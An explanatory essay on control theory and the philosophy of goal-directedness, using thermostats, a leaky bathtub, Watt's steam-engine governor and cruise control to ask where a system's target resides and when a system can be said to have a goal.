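# Control systems and causal systems: the role of an objective, and why abstract objectives are hard to specify

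## What control theory means by a target

Control theory is the part of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with making a system behave in a wanted way, such as keeping a room warm, a ship on course, or an aircraft on its glide path to the runway. These are ordinary physical systems. Everything that happens in a heater has a cause, and a full list of those causes, from the gas in the pipe to the draught under the door, would fully explain the heater's behaviour. Every control system is therefore a causal system, but it also has a target.

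Control theory usually defines control in terms of a target, meaning a value, range or set of states that the system is to reach or keep. Sontag (1998), in *Mathematical Control Theory*, defines controlling an object as influencing its behaviour to achieve a desired goal. The University of Waterloo's *What is Control Theory?* defines the whole field in nearly the same words. However, FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on a textbook's companion site, defines control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems, without mentioning a goal. A goal appears two sentences later, in the description of design, which requires the finished system to be stable and to have the "desired behavior".

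### The parts of a room heater

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* uses a household furnace with a thermostat to introduce the parts that engineers name in larger control systems. The house is the process, and the furnace is the actuator, the device that can act on the process. Together they form the plant, which is the thing to be controlled. Room temperature is the controlled variable, and a sensor in the thermostat measures it. The setting on the dial is the reference, or set point, a target that takes the form of a signal or setting inside the controller. The controller subtracts the measured temperature from the reference to get the error. A disturbance is any outside influence that would move the temperature if nothing opposed it, such as wind, an open door, or the steady loss of heat through the walls.

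Suppose it is 10 °C outside and the thermostat has been set to 13 °C overnight. At six in the morning the setting goes up to 18 °C. The error jumps to about five degrees, the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace supplies heat much faster than the house loses it. The room warms until it is slightly above 18 °C. Then the furnace shuts off, the house cools slowly, and the furnace lights again once the temperature drops slightly below 18 °C. The cycle continues as long as the furnace can supply more heat than the house loses.

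A fall in temperature turns the heating on, and a rise turns it off. This is negative feedback, in which a change in a variable produces effects that oppose the change. Feedback can also reinforce a change, as when melting glaciers expose darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice.

### Two senses of "causal"

A system is causal, in the everyday sense, if changing one of its variables would change another. Opening the window would cool the room, and opening the gas valve would warm it. The dial is a cause too, since turning it from 13 °C to 18 °C changes the room's temperature. The reference, which the dial sets, is therefore one of the causes in the heating system. It is unusual because, over a wide range of weather, the room's temperature depends heavily on it and hardly at all on the weather.

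Engineers also use "causal system" as a technical term for a system whose output depends only on present and past inputs. A program that smooths a finished sound recording can use later samples, so it is not causal in this sense. Anything that runs in real time is causal, including a falling stone and a heater, so the technical sense doesn't distinguish control systems from other physical systems. The question about targets concerns only the everyday sense.

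A loop can seem to conflict with that sense, because the temperature affects the valve and the valve affects the temperature. *Historical Introduction*, which opens a control textbook for physicists, addresses this by noting that the controller first measures and then responds.

### What four parts of the theory ask for

Stabilisation means keeping a system at an equilibrium, a state in which its variables no longer change, or bringing it back there after a push. An equilibrium doesn't need a target. A ball that rolls into a valley comes to rest at the bottom because of slope and friction alone. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, points out that if a stable equilibrium were enough for control, control systems would be everywhere and the word would no longer distinguish anything. He suggests that control theorists have in mind something more like a ball that stays at one point on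 the valley's side while the valley changes shape. A target enters when someone chooses which equilibrium to keep. A Segway, the two-wheeled vehicle that falls over if its controller is off, has one equilibrium when upright and another when flat on the ground. Nothing in the equations makes either one better, and the upright one is the target because the rider prefers it.

In tracking, the target can change over time. During a landing approach, an autopilot receives an electronic signal that marks the desired path and adjusts the control surfaces to keep the aircraft close to it. Holding a room at 18 °C is the special case in which the target is constant. *Historical Introduction* also lists goals that don't specify a value: stopping an oscillation, suppressing chaotic motion, or keeping two systems in step with each other whatever trajectories they follow. Many trajectories would satisfy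 any of these goals, so a target need not be a number with a tolerance around it.

Optimal control starts from a cost function, which ranks possible courses of events by assigning each a number. Sontag gives the example of engineers computing the spacecraft trajectory that minimises either travel time or fuel use. These will generally be different trajectories, so "the best trajectory" has no definite meaning until the engineers choose a cost function. The term "objective" covers both a target and a cost or reward function that ranks outcomes.

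Controllability is a different kind of question. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, a founding paper of 1960, Kalman asked which properties of a fixed plant matter for control. He defines a plant's state as the smallest collection of numbers that one must know now to predict what the plant will do later. As Gilbert (1963) gives Kalman's definition, a system is controllable if some control action can transfer "any initial state" to "any desired state" in a finite time. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Automatic control theory*, calls the final state the "target of the control". But Kalman's definition covers every pair of initial and final states, without singling out any state as the one to reach.

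Kalman defines a controllable state as one that some input can bring to zero, having set the desired state to zero for simplicity. In the linear plants he studies, if every state can be brought to zero, then any state can be brought to any other. To see why, let F be the matrix that governs how the plant moves when left alone. An input takes the plant from state a to state b in time T exactly when it would bring the state a − e^(−FT)b to zero in the same time.

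The simplest plants that fail the test do so for obvious reasons. In an example from the textbook section *Classical controllability*, a single state x changes at a rate u, which can be anything from 0 to 1. No input takes x from 1 to 0, because x cannot decrease. A perfectly insulated room with a heater and no cooling would behave the same way.

Kalman has a less obvious case, with two identical units that share one input. One can picture them as two equal rooms with a single valve that heats both. Let x₁ and x₂ be their temperatures above the outside air, and choose the units so that

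dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u.

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates u and gives d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂). The temperature difference between the rooms decays at the same rate whatever the valve does, so the valve can warm both rooms but cannot hold one warm and the other cold. Kalman's general test gives the same result. A plant with n state variables, where the vector d describes how the input enters, is completely controllable if and only if d, Fd, and so on up to Fⁿ⁻¹d are linearly independent. Here n is 2 and Fd is −d, so the plant is not completely controllable.

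All of this is true of the two rooms whether the tenants want 15 °C or 25 °C, or if there are no tenants. It does limit what tenants could have, since Kalman shows that the optimal regulation problem, in its general form, has a solution if and only if the system is completely controllable. But a control law, the rule that turns measurements into inputs, also requires someone to specify the desired states. In Kalman's account, the input must depend on the state of the plant and on all present and future desired states.

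The theory of what can be controlled thus needs no particular target, but designing or judging a controller requires one. The standard design goals in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* show this. Tracking means keeping the output close to a command, and disturbance rejection means, in the simplest case, holding it near a constant set point. Robustness means still meeting the other goals when the model of the plant is somewhat wrong. An engineer who knew everything about a house except what its owner wanted could predict the temperature under every possible use of the valve, but could not say whether 15 °C was a failure.

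Controllability is arguably not quite free of purposes, because someone must decide which quantities count as inputs. Kalman explains an input as a quantity that we must be able to change. This is a much weaker assumption than a target, since it requires someone who could act on the plant but does not specify what they would be trying to achieve.

### Where an objective may sit

If design requires an objective, that objective may be in the designer's specification, in a part of the device, or in an observer's description.

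A boiler on a timer burns for the same hours every day, whatever the weather. Its installer wanted a warm house, but nothing in the boiler represents a temperature or registers an error. Engineers call this open-loop control, meaning that the controller does not use measurements of the variable it is meant to affect. The objective is only in the specification. Sontag's spacecraft is a mixed case. The minimum-fuel calculation typically produces a preprogrammed flight plan, so the cost function stays with the engineers on the ground. During the flight, feedback systems correct deviations from the computed trajectory, which serves as their reference.

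A thermostat's dial holds an explicit target, meaning one kept in a separate part that anyone can reset without changing the rest of the machine. An implicit target is determined by the parameters of the whole mechanism together, so it can be found only by analysis. The float valve in a toilet cistern comes close to having an implicit target. *Historical Introduction* traces the mechanism to the water clocks of Ktesibios, a Greek engineer in Alexandria in the third century BC. A ball floats on the water and closes the inlet as the level rises. The ball, the arm and the position of the valve together determine the level at which the water settles, and none of them holds a setting to compare with a measured level. A plumber can still change the level by bending the arm, so the line between explicit and implicit targets is not perfectly sharp. Like the float valve, regulators before 1900 were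 generally direct-acting, which means that the element that measured the quantity also had to change it. Engineers only gradually came to treat the sensor, the controller and the actuator as separate.

An observer can attribute an objective to a device without having seen a specification or the inside of the device. Someone who watches a room's temperature stay steady as the weather changes may well say that the system is trying to keep the room at 18 °C. Joslyn calls this view "intentional control", after the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. On Joslyn's account, the goal is how the stable region appears to an observer who ignores the mechanism. The feedback loop also depends partly on the observer. *Historical Introduction* describes it as a theoretical construct imposed on a system,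 easy to identify where wires connect separate boxes and much harder to identify in the climate, where sea ice and ocean take the controller's place and nobody wrote a specification.

The objective a controller pursues can differ from the one people want. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20 °C in a living room, close to a roaring fire, while someone in the study is uncomfortably cold. The error inside the device is zero or near it, so an observer who saw only the thermostat's readings would call the control excellent. The temperature at the sensor is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that is wanted. The same chapter retells a story, without presenting it as fact, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer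 under a cold tap while the batch was dangerously hot.

### Levels of abstraction

The householder in these examples wants to be warm, and the dial holds a number. The two differ in level of abstraction, which is a matter of how many different concrete states count as meeting the same description. A short ladder of targets for one room shows the range:

- 21 °C
- between 20 and 22 °C
- warm
- comfortable

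A thermometer can show whether the room meets either of the first two. "Warm" covers more temperatures, and someone has to decide where it begins. "Comfortable" covers 17 °C for someone cooking in a thick jumper and 25 °C with a breeze for someone in a shirt, but it may leave out 21 °C for someone with a fever. The states that count as comfortable do not correspond to any single range of temperatures, so widening the tolerance around the set point will not capture them.

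A thermostat compares the measured temperature with a set point, so someone must either translate "comfortable" into a number of degrees or supply a procedure that does. Some recent thermostats use such a procedure. They register when people are at home with a motion detector and learn from the patterns what the temperature should be at each hour of the day. The set point is still an explicit number of degrees, but it is produced by a rule the designers chose, and no one in the house may ever have chosen the number itself.

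## A bathtub and a thermostat

A thermostat's target is easy to find because it is a number on a dial. The water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out also settles at a steady level, though nobody need have chosen it. Suppose the tap delivers 10 litres a minute and the drain lets out 0.5 litres a minute for each centimetre of depth. (The flow through a real drain grows more slowly than the depth, but a proportional drain keeps the arithmetic simple.) At 20 cm, the outflow matches the inflow. Negative feedback keeps the water near this level, because shallower water drains more slowly than the tap runs, and deeper water drains faster.

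If we now double the drain coefficient to 1 litre a minute per centimetre, the outflow immediately jumps to 20 litres a minute. If the tub holds 5 litres per centimetre of depth, the level starts to fall at 2 cm a minute. After five minutes, the depth is down to 13.7 cm and the outflow to 13.7 litres a minute. The water eventually settles at 10 cm, half its original depth, and the outflow returns to its original 10 litres a minute.

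Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, analyses a bathtub of this kind, taken from Iwasaki and Simon's work on causal models of changing systems. Widening the drain raises the outflow a minute later, but not in the long run. The long-run claim holds only if nobody interferes with the depth. If a helper with a hose keeps the water at 20 cm after the drain has doubled, the helper must add another 10 litres a minute, and the drain will pass 20 litres a minute for as long as the hose runs.

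So negative feedback keeps the outflow constant when the drain changes, even though nobody set a target for it. Weinberger concludes that negative feedback does not distinguish even the steam-engine governor, a standard example of a control device, from simpler stable systems.

A room with a heater of fixed output obeys the same equation as the bath. Heat replaces water, the temperature difference from outdoors replaces depth, and the leakiness of the walls and windows replaces the drain. If it is 10 °C outside and the heater keeps the room at 20 °C, opening a window that doubles the rate of heat loss per degree will bring the room down to 15 °C. With a thermostat, the furnace runs for longer as the room cools, until it supplies twice as much heat and the room stays near 20 °C. The thermostat makes the heat supply depend on the room's temperature, whereas the bath tap delivers 10 litres a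 minute at any depth. A float valve on the tap, like the one in a toilet cistern, would make the flow depend on the depth.

### A cause without a correlation

This link has an odd statistical effect. Suppose that the thermostat works perfectly and that the outdoor temperature varies from day to day. Let the heating effect be the number of degrees by which the furnace warms the room. Then

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + heating effect

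heating effect = 20 − outdoor temperature

When it is 5 °C outside, the furnace adds 15 degrees, and when it is 12 °C outside, it adds 8. Substituting the second equation into the first gives an indoor temperature of 20 °C every day. The outdoor temperature is still a cause of the indoor temperature, since the house would get cold on a cold night if the furnace were off. Yet a year of readings would show no relation between the two, because the indoor temperature never varies. (Their covariance is zero, and their correlation is undefined.) The readings would show a perfect negative correlation between the outdoor temperature and the heating effect, even though the thermostat does not measure the outdoor temperature.

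Many methods for inferring causes from data rely on an assumption called Faithfulness, which is roughly that there is no causation without correlation. Exceptions would require separate causal effects to cancel exactly, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems routinely violate this assumption because they work by cancelling the effects of disturbances. He simulated a simple controller whose output changes at a rate proportional to the error, and subjected it to a slow random disturbance for 1,000 simulated seconds. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although neither acts directly on the other. The controlled variable, which connects them, had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable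 from zero. Neither more data nor moderate changes to the controller's parameters would have revealed the missing correlations.

People who don't know about the controller can easily misread such a system. In Kennaway's example, someone lights a candle next to a thermostat and the rest of the room gets colder. The thermostat senses only its own temperature, but an investigator who noticed that the furnace slows down whenever the candle is lit might look for a candle detector.

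A missing correlation may not be enough to identify a control system. Kennaway contrasts his controller with a ball in a bowl. A ball pushed by a steady force comes to rest at a distance proportional to the force, so its position still shows the disturbance. He also says that the leaky bathtub is not a control system, which seems right for the depth, since it changes whenever the tap or the drain does. The outflow is a harder case. If the drain widens and narrows slowly over several weeks, the outflow stays at 10 litres a minute, while the depth falls as the drain widens and rises as it narrows. Daily readings would show no correlation between the size of the drain and the flow through it.

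The equations also match. The depth accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow, just as the output of Kennaway's controller accumulates the difference between the reference and the controlled variable. Mathematically, the bath is a controller of its own outflow, with the tap as the reference. A missing correlation is good evidence that something is compensating for a disturbance, but it can't show that the compensating system is a controller in any richer sense. The bath also compensates for only some disturbances. A second tap running at 2 litres a minute would raise the outflow to 12, and a crack in the side that leaked 2 would reduce the flow through the drain to 8. The tub has no way to bring the flow back to 10 in either case.

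The two equations for the room assume perfect control and no noise. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) works through a case in which a householder adjusts the heating each morning to suit the outdoor temperature, with small random mistakes. Indoor temperature is still uncorrelated with outdoor temperature. But because of the mistakes, the heating may differ by half a degree between two equally cold days, and the indoor temperature then differs by half a degree too. A regression of indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and heating can therefore recover their true effects. Under perfect control, equally cold days would always get the same heating, and the regression could not separate the two causes.

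This recovery depends on the householder's mistakes being unrelated to the other things that warm the room. A thermostat measures the room itself, so the furnace also compensates for sunshine, cooking and guests. If two days are equally cold outside, the one with less heating was probably sunnier, and the room was no colder. Kennaway simulated this problem with an observer who could measure only the disturbances responsible for 90% of the variation. If the observer had known all the disturbances, adding them to the controller's output would have predicted the controlled variable exactly. With the remaining 10% unknown, the correlation fell to 0.132. The pattern also changes when disturbances are faster than the controller. A gust through the door cools the room before the furnace can respond.

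### Purpose as control by error

The debate over which machines have goals is much older than this statistical work. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed a classification that covers both machines and living things. It grew out of wartime work on predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes the essay as central to the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

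Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour active if the object is the source of the energy in its output, and passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in space or time with some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its hands move toward no final condition, even though its designer had a purpose. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if the remaining error controls it, which they equate with negative feedback. The torpedo responds to signals it has already received, so its behaviour can be teleological without a future event causing a present one, which teleology had seemed to require and which had long made philosophers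 distrust it.

Whether a heating system passes these tests depends on where we draw its boundary. It passes if we include the furnace and its fuel. The thermostat alone is more doubtful, because the energy it controls stays outside it, and Rosenblueth and colleagues class such cases as passive. The bath is passive on the most natural reading, since the tap supplies both the water and its energy. Without the energy condition, the bath would be hard to exclude, because its net flow depends on the gap between the present depth and 20 cm. Whether 20 cm is a goal, or just the depth at which the water level stops changing, would then depend on the words "may be interpreted", which Rosenblueth and colleagues admit are vague.

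The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the proposal in 1950. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, say he objected to almost everything in the essay, including their criteria for purpose, their use of the word "correlation" and their claim that a system may reach a final condition. His most lasting objection concerns goals that do not exist. Someone who searches a drawer for a key that a locksmith melted down years ago is acting on purpose, but cannot reach a correlation with the key or receive signals from it. Rosenblueth and colleagues do allow for a goal that sends no signals during the act itself, as when a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim, but the frog, unlike the key, exists.

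This is a serious problem for a definition built around torpedoes, but much less of one for thermostats. A thermostat's setting fixes its target temperature whether or not the room ever reaches it. On a night of −15 °C, the furnace might run continuously without warming the room above 16 °C. Anyone could still read the 20 °C target from the dial and see that the system was four degrees short.

### Success, failure and the cat at the mousehole

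Other writers looked for goal-directedness in the pattern of a system's behaviour, whatever mechanism produced it. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) reviews this tradition, which includes work by Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite in the early 1950s, and defines its two main terms. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. It is persistent if, for some range of disturbances, it compensates to stay on course. A falcon is both, because it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves.

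On these accounts, a system's goal-directedness depends on how it is organised now, and its designer's intentions don't determine it. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

The heated room is plastic and persistent with respect to 20 °C, but unfortunately so is the bath with respect to a depth of 20 cm. The bath settles at that depth whether it starts empty or at 35 cm, and if someone tips in a bucket of water, the extra depth increases the outflow until the surplus has drained. The thermostat handles lasting changes better, since it can keep the room at 20 °C with a window open all day, while a wider drain permanently changes the bath's depth. But this is a difference in the range of disturbances each can handle, and the definition of persistence requires only some range.

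Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, raised a different problem. If having a goal means reaching an outcome despite obstacles, it is unclear what to say about a system that never reaches it. In his example, as Tugby retells it, a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The cat's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, but also the hypothesis that it is after a bird. Machines can fail too. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots a moving target, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses the target altogether.

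The obvious reply appeals to what the system would have done, for example that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that the simplest versions of this reply either face counterexamples or become vacuous, much like attempts to define fragility as breaking when struck. Suppose a thermostat's fuse blows whenever anyone opens a window. On a calm evening with the windows shut, the thermostat controls the room's temperature well, but it would not compensate for an open window. We could say that it would compensate unless something interfered, but that claim is nearly vacuous if any failure can count as interference.

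Tugby suggests we take seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a genuine property of some systems, perhaps a kind of power, that can't be reduced to such conditionals. We may need such a property for the cat, but it is hard to see what it would add for the thermostat, since the dial already determines which temperature the room has failed to reach. The bath has no equivalent of the dial. If the drain were so narrow that the water would have settled at 60 cm in a deeper tub, but this one overflowed at 40 cm, we could calculate the 20 cm difference but would have little reason to call it a failure.

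### Keeping out the marble

A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is also plastic and persistent, but the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel did not think it had a goal. Following Sommerhoff, he added a requirement called orthogonality, under which the variables involved must be independent of one another. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* explains this to mean that no known law of nature may determine the value of one variable from the value of the other.

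The bath fails this test. Water pressure depends on depth, so for a given drain the outflow does too, and nobody can disconnect them. The heated house seems to pass, because nothing in the physics of weather or gas makes a furnace burn harder on cold days. Only the thermostat connects the furnace to the weather, and cutting its wires breaks that connection.

But Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the requirement somewhat obscure, and the thermostat shows one reason why. Its wires and switches obey natural laws too, so once it is installed, the furnace and the temperature are no longer independent. To treat them as independent, we have to consider the components apart from their arrangement, and the requirement does not specify how much of that arrangement to ignore.

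The reference to known laws also complicates the classification by making it depend on the state of science. In 1961 Nagel himself observed that people once regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed, because each seemed to be heading for its natural place. He thought it an open question whether the line between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. Okasha raises the more general concern that Nagel and his opponents assumed they already knew which systems had goals, apart from a few hard cases, and tested their definitions against those judgments. This is a reasonable way to clarify a concept, but it means that a condition added to exclude the marble can't also be evidence that the marble has no goal.

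A more physical criterion also excludes the marble. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* points out that a stable system returns to equilibrium without any work, whereas a goal-directed system must intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Kennaway likewise excludes a nail, however well it holds an object in place, because a control system uses a source of energy to hold its variable at the reference value. A heated house in winter meets this criterion because it would cool to the outdoor temperature if the furnace stopped.

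Using energy can't be sufficient, though, since a boiler on a timer uses it too. Energy use has to depend on the deviation. Even then, the float valve in a cistern is a borderline case, because the rising water itself closes the valve, and it's not clear whether this counts as active intervention.

### Resetting the target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* treats many of these distinctions as matters of degree. It defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve from a broad range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The definition applies to the whole system, without first separating an agent from its surroundings. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system under this definition, and by the same reasoning the bath is too.

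The definition does exclude some things. If someone moves a billiard ball while the others are still rolling, the balls will probably all stop in different places than they would have otherwise. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water inside a bottle, but if a drop escapes, nothing brings it back.

*The ground of optimization* then compares optimizing systems in three respects. Robustness is the number and size of the perturbations a system can withstand. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part being optimized. Retargetability is whether a tiny physical change could give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory registers in a robot that moves a vase would send the vase somewhere else, but no comparably small change would move the bottom of a valley.

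The heated house scores well on all three. It copes with many disturbances, the heating equipment is distinct from the room, and a small turn of the dial changes the target from 18 °C to 21 °C. The drawback of duality is that small damage to the equipment, such as a broken wire, can end control altogether.

The bath is less straightforward, since a small turn of the tap also has an effect. At 12 litres a minute, the water would settle at 24 cm instead of 20. But the tap differs from the thermostat's dial in two ways. First, the depth of the water depends on the drain as much as on the tap, whereas the temperature of the room depends mainly on the dial's setting, across a wide range of windows and weather. Second, the tap supplies the water, whereas the dial only sends a signal to the furnace, which supplies the heat. The long-run outflow does depend on the tap alone, but only because the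 water that flows out comes from the tap, so doubling the outflow requires twice as much water through it.

A target that is easy to reset and largely determines the outcome therefore distinguishes the thermostat from the bath better than feedback or persistence does. This test would not exclude every implicit target, because a float valve with a bendable arm is also easy to reset.

### One switch

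The philosopher Jonathan Bennett would still deny that a thermostat has a goal. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he grants that its behaviour has the right general shape, because we can say that it "wants" the room warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will achieve this, and closes the switch. We can't say the same of a vending machine, which doesn't do what it "thinks" will bring it a coin. But a single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does. Its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F (about 19 and 21 °C), and we can explain why without mentioning 68 °F as a goal or any beliefs and desires. Bennett holds that when one mechanical account covers the same behaviour as the goal account, the goal account is false.

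He calls his test the unity condition. An explanation in terms of goals is justified only if it brings together behaviours that no single mechanical generalisation covers. An animal may get food by running, digging, swimming or keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. Probably no single physiological description covers all of these and nothing else, but "it does what it thinks will bring it food" does. This explanation also lets us make predictions we otherwise couldn't, such as that the animal will somehow go after a particular rabbit. The test is a matter of degree: behaviour with thousands of different mechanisms passes easily, while behaviour with only a few passes only moderately well.

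Donald Davidson took this to mean that a creature could lose its claim to have goals once someone discovered its mechanism. Bennett replies that the claim depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows of it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no real intentions. Bennett accepts this if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, and he doubts that we would intuitively think otherwise. But if many different kinds of evidence lead to the same movement, the creature already satisfies his condition.

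By this standard the bath and the simple thermostat both fail. A building that could run a furnace, open vents and lower blinds in response to several kinds of measurement might come closer to passing. The argument is persuasive about thoughts and wants, since nobody needs beliefs to explain a switch, but it is less persuasive against a target in the engineer's sense. "Closes at 66 and opens at 70" is true for only one position of the dial. To cover the other positions, we have to say that the switch closes two degrees below the setting and opens two degrees above it, which makes the setting a variable in the mechanical explanation. A full mechanical account of the bath gives the depth as the inflow divided by the drain coefficient, and neither of those is a setting for the depth.

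## The steam-engine governor and cruise control

The governor that James Watt and Matthew Boulton fitted to their steam engines is harder to classify than the bath or the thermostat, because it was meant to regulate speed but had no dial. One engine might drive a row of looms. Starting another loom increases the engine's load, and the others slow down unless the engine gets more steam.

The governor came from windmills. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, describes how Boulton visited the Albion Mill in London and saw a spinning pendulum controlling the gap between the millstones. By the end of the 1780s his firm, Boulton and Watt, was using a similar pendulum to control steam. The firm tried to keep it secret, but others were copying it by 1793.

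### From speed to steam

The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms hanging from it, each with a heavy ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards. The arms move a sleeve, which adjusts a throttle valve in the steam pipe. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and the valve lets in less steam. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve lets in more.

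Once the arms have settled, their angle θ from the vertical satisfies

cos θ = g/(lω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With 30 cm arms and a spindle turning 60 times a minute, the angle is about 34°. At 66 turns a minute it is about 47°. Below about 55 turns a minute the arms hang straight down, and the governor has no effect.

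When a worker starts another loom, the load exceeds the torque (turning force) from the steam, so the engine slows. The arms drop, the valve opens and the torque rises until it equals the new load. The engine then stops slowing, but it doesn't regain its old speed, because at that speed the arms would rise again and cut off the extra steam that the new loom needs.

Weinberger points out that a governor of this design could not work if it kept the speed perfectly constant. The arms both sense the speed and move the valve, so the valve can supply a different amount of steam only if the speed is different.

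### A permanent shortfall

A simple equation gives the size of this difference. Let the governor supply steam according to

steam torque = k(100 − speed) + 50,

with speed in revolutions a minute and torque in arbitrary units. This is proportional control, or action in proportion to the present error. The constant k, called the gain, is the amount of extra torque for each revolution a minute below 100. The 50 is a fixed amount called the bias.

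At a load of 50, the engine runs steadily at 100 revolutions a minute. Suppose the load rises to 70, k = 5, and each unit of missing torque slows the engine by 0.1 revolutions a minute every second. At first 20 units are missing, so the speed falls by 2 a second. At a speed of 98, the steam torque has risen to 60, so the speed falls by only 1 a second. At 96, the steam torque is 70, which balances the load, and the engine stays at 96 as long as the load stays at 70.

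With k = 20, the same load brings the speed down only to 99. In general the engine settles at

speed = 100 − (load − 50)/k,

so a lighter load of 30 gives 104 with the smaller gain and 101 with the larger one. A larger gain makes the error smaller but never removes it.

The real governor is nonlinear. Weinberger, working from a textbook by Beltrami, finds that its steady speed varies inversely with the square root of F, the load plus a constant that depends on the linkage. He considers this a fairly weak dependence on load, but the constant matters as much as the square root. If F were just the load, increasing the load from 50 to 70 would slow the engine from 100 to about 85. If the linkage added a constant of 450, F would go from 500 to 520, and the engine would slow only to about 98.

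An enormous gain would leave only a tiny error, but it often makes the governor unstable. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained that as the governing power increases, there is generally a limit at which disturbances stop dying away and turn into a jerking motion that grows more violent.

### The missing twenty

Cruise control in a car removes the error in another way. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation describes it as comparing the current speed with the desired speed to derive an error. If it acted only on the present error, the car would lose speed on every hill and stay slow until the top. Integral control adds an action in proportion to the error accumulated over time:

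engine torque = 5(100 − speed) + 50 + 0.5 × accumulated error.

Speed is now measured in km/h, so running 2 km/h too slow for 3 seconds adds 6 to the accumulated error. Suppose a flat road requires a torque of 50 and a long hill requires 70, and each unit of missing torque again slows the car by 0.1 km/h every second.

| Seconds after the hill begins | Speed (km/h) | Torque from present error | Torque from accumulated error | Total torque |
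|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 97.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 69.5 |
| 10 | 98.0 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 72.2 |
| 20 | 99.4 | 2.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| Long run | 100.0 | 0 | 20 | 70 |

At first the present error supplies most of the extra torque. As the car regains speed, the accumulated error supplies a growing share, and eventually all 20 units. The car cannot settle at any speed other than the set speed on this hill. At 99, for instance, the last term would grow by half a unit every second, so the car would speed up.

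When the road levels out, the controller is still adding the 20 units that the hill required. The car speeds up to about 103 km/h, and driving above 100 gradually brings the accumulated error back to zero. Doubling the 0.5 in the equation would supply the missing torque sooner, but the car would overshoot 100 while still on the hill.

### Where is the hundred?

Textbook equations for Watt's governor include a "desired speed", along with the arm angle and steam torque that go with it. Weinberger argues that this desired speed is a modelling convenience that doesn't correspond to any variable in the machine. The engine settles at a different speed for each load, so the "desired" angle and torque would also have to change with the load. Beltrami treats them as constants, which is harmless on Weinberger's analysis because the two changes cancel out in the equations.

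The simplified governor leads to the same conclusion by a shorter route. With k = 5, its equation multiplies out to

steam torque = 550 − 5 × speed.

But 5(96 − speed) + 70 and 5(110 − speed) + 0 also equal 550 − 5 × speed. These are three descriptions of one machine, with "desired speeds" of 100, 96 and 110. The 100 is only the speed that corresponds to a load of 50. We can also read Beltrami's constants as one point on the governor's curve, in which case they don't need to change with the load. Whether we read the constants as fixed or as changing with the load, the machine has no single speed to which it returns.

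In the cruise control, changing the bias cannot offset a change to the 100 in the accumulated error. If an engineer changes the 100 to 96, the car will settle at 96 on every hill and on the flat. The bias no longer affects the final speed. With a bias of 60 instead of 50, the accumulated error would supply 10 units on the hill instead of 20, and the car would still return to 100. Weinberger concludes that an integral controller must somehow track its set point internally and that a proportional controller need not.

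Weinberger also proposes describing what Watt's governor does as "matching", which he contrasts with fixing a quantity at one value. In the long run, the load determines how much steam the engine receives, much as the tap determines the outflow of the bath. If someone fits longer arms, the engine will settle at a lower speed but use the same steam torque as before, because the load hasn't changed. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, had already used the governor to study violations of Faithfulness, which he distinguishes from cases in which two causal paths cancel.

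The governor does match steam to load, but matching is too easy to achieve to fully explain its function. With k = 1/3, our simplified governor would match a load of 70 perfectly while the engine ran at 40 revolutions a minute, and the looms would be nearly useless. The cruise control also matches torque to load. A good governor achieves the match with a smaller change in speed than a bad one. Weinberger accepts that a narrow range of speeds is desirable, and he acknowledges that many accounts of the governor mention how it adjusts the steam to the load. He objects that the standard mathematical treatment obscures this adjustment.

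### Clamping the speed

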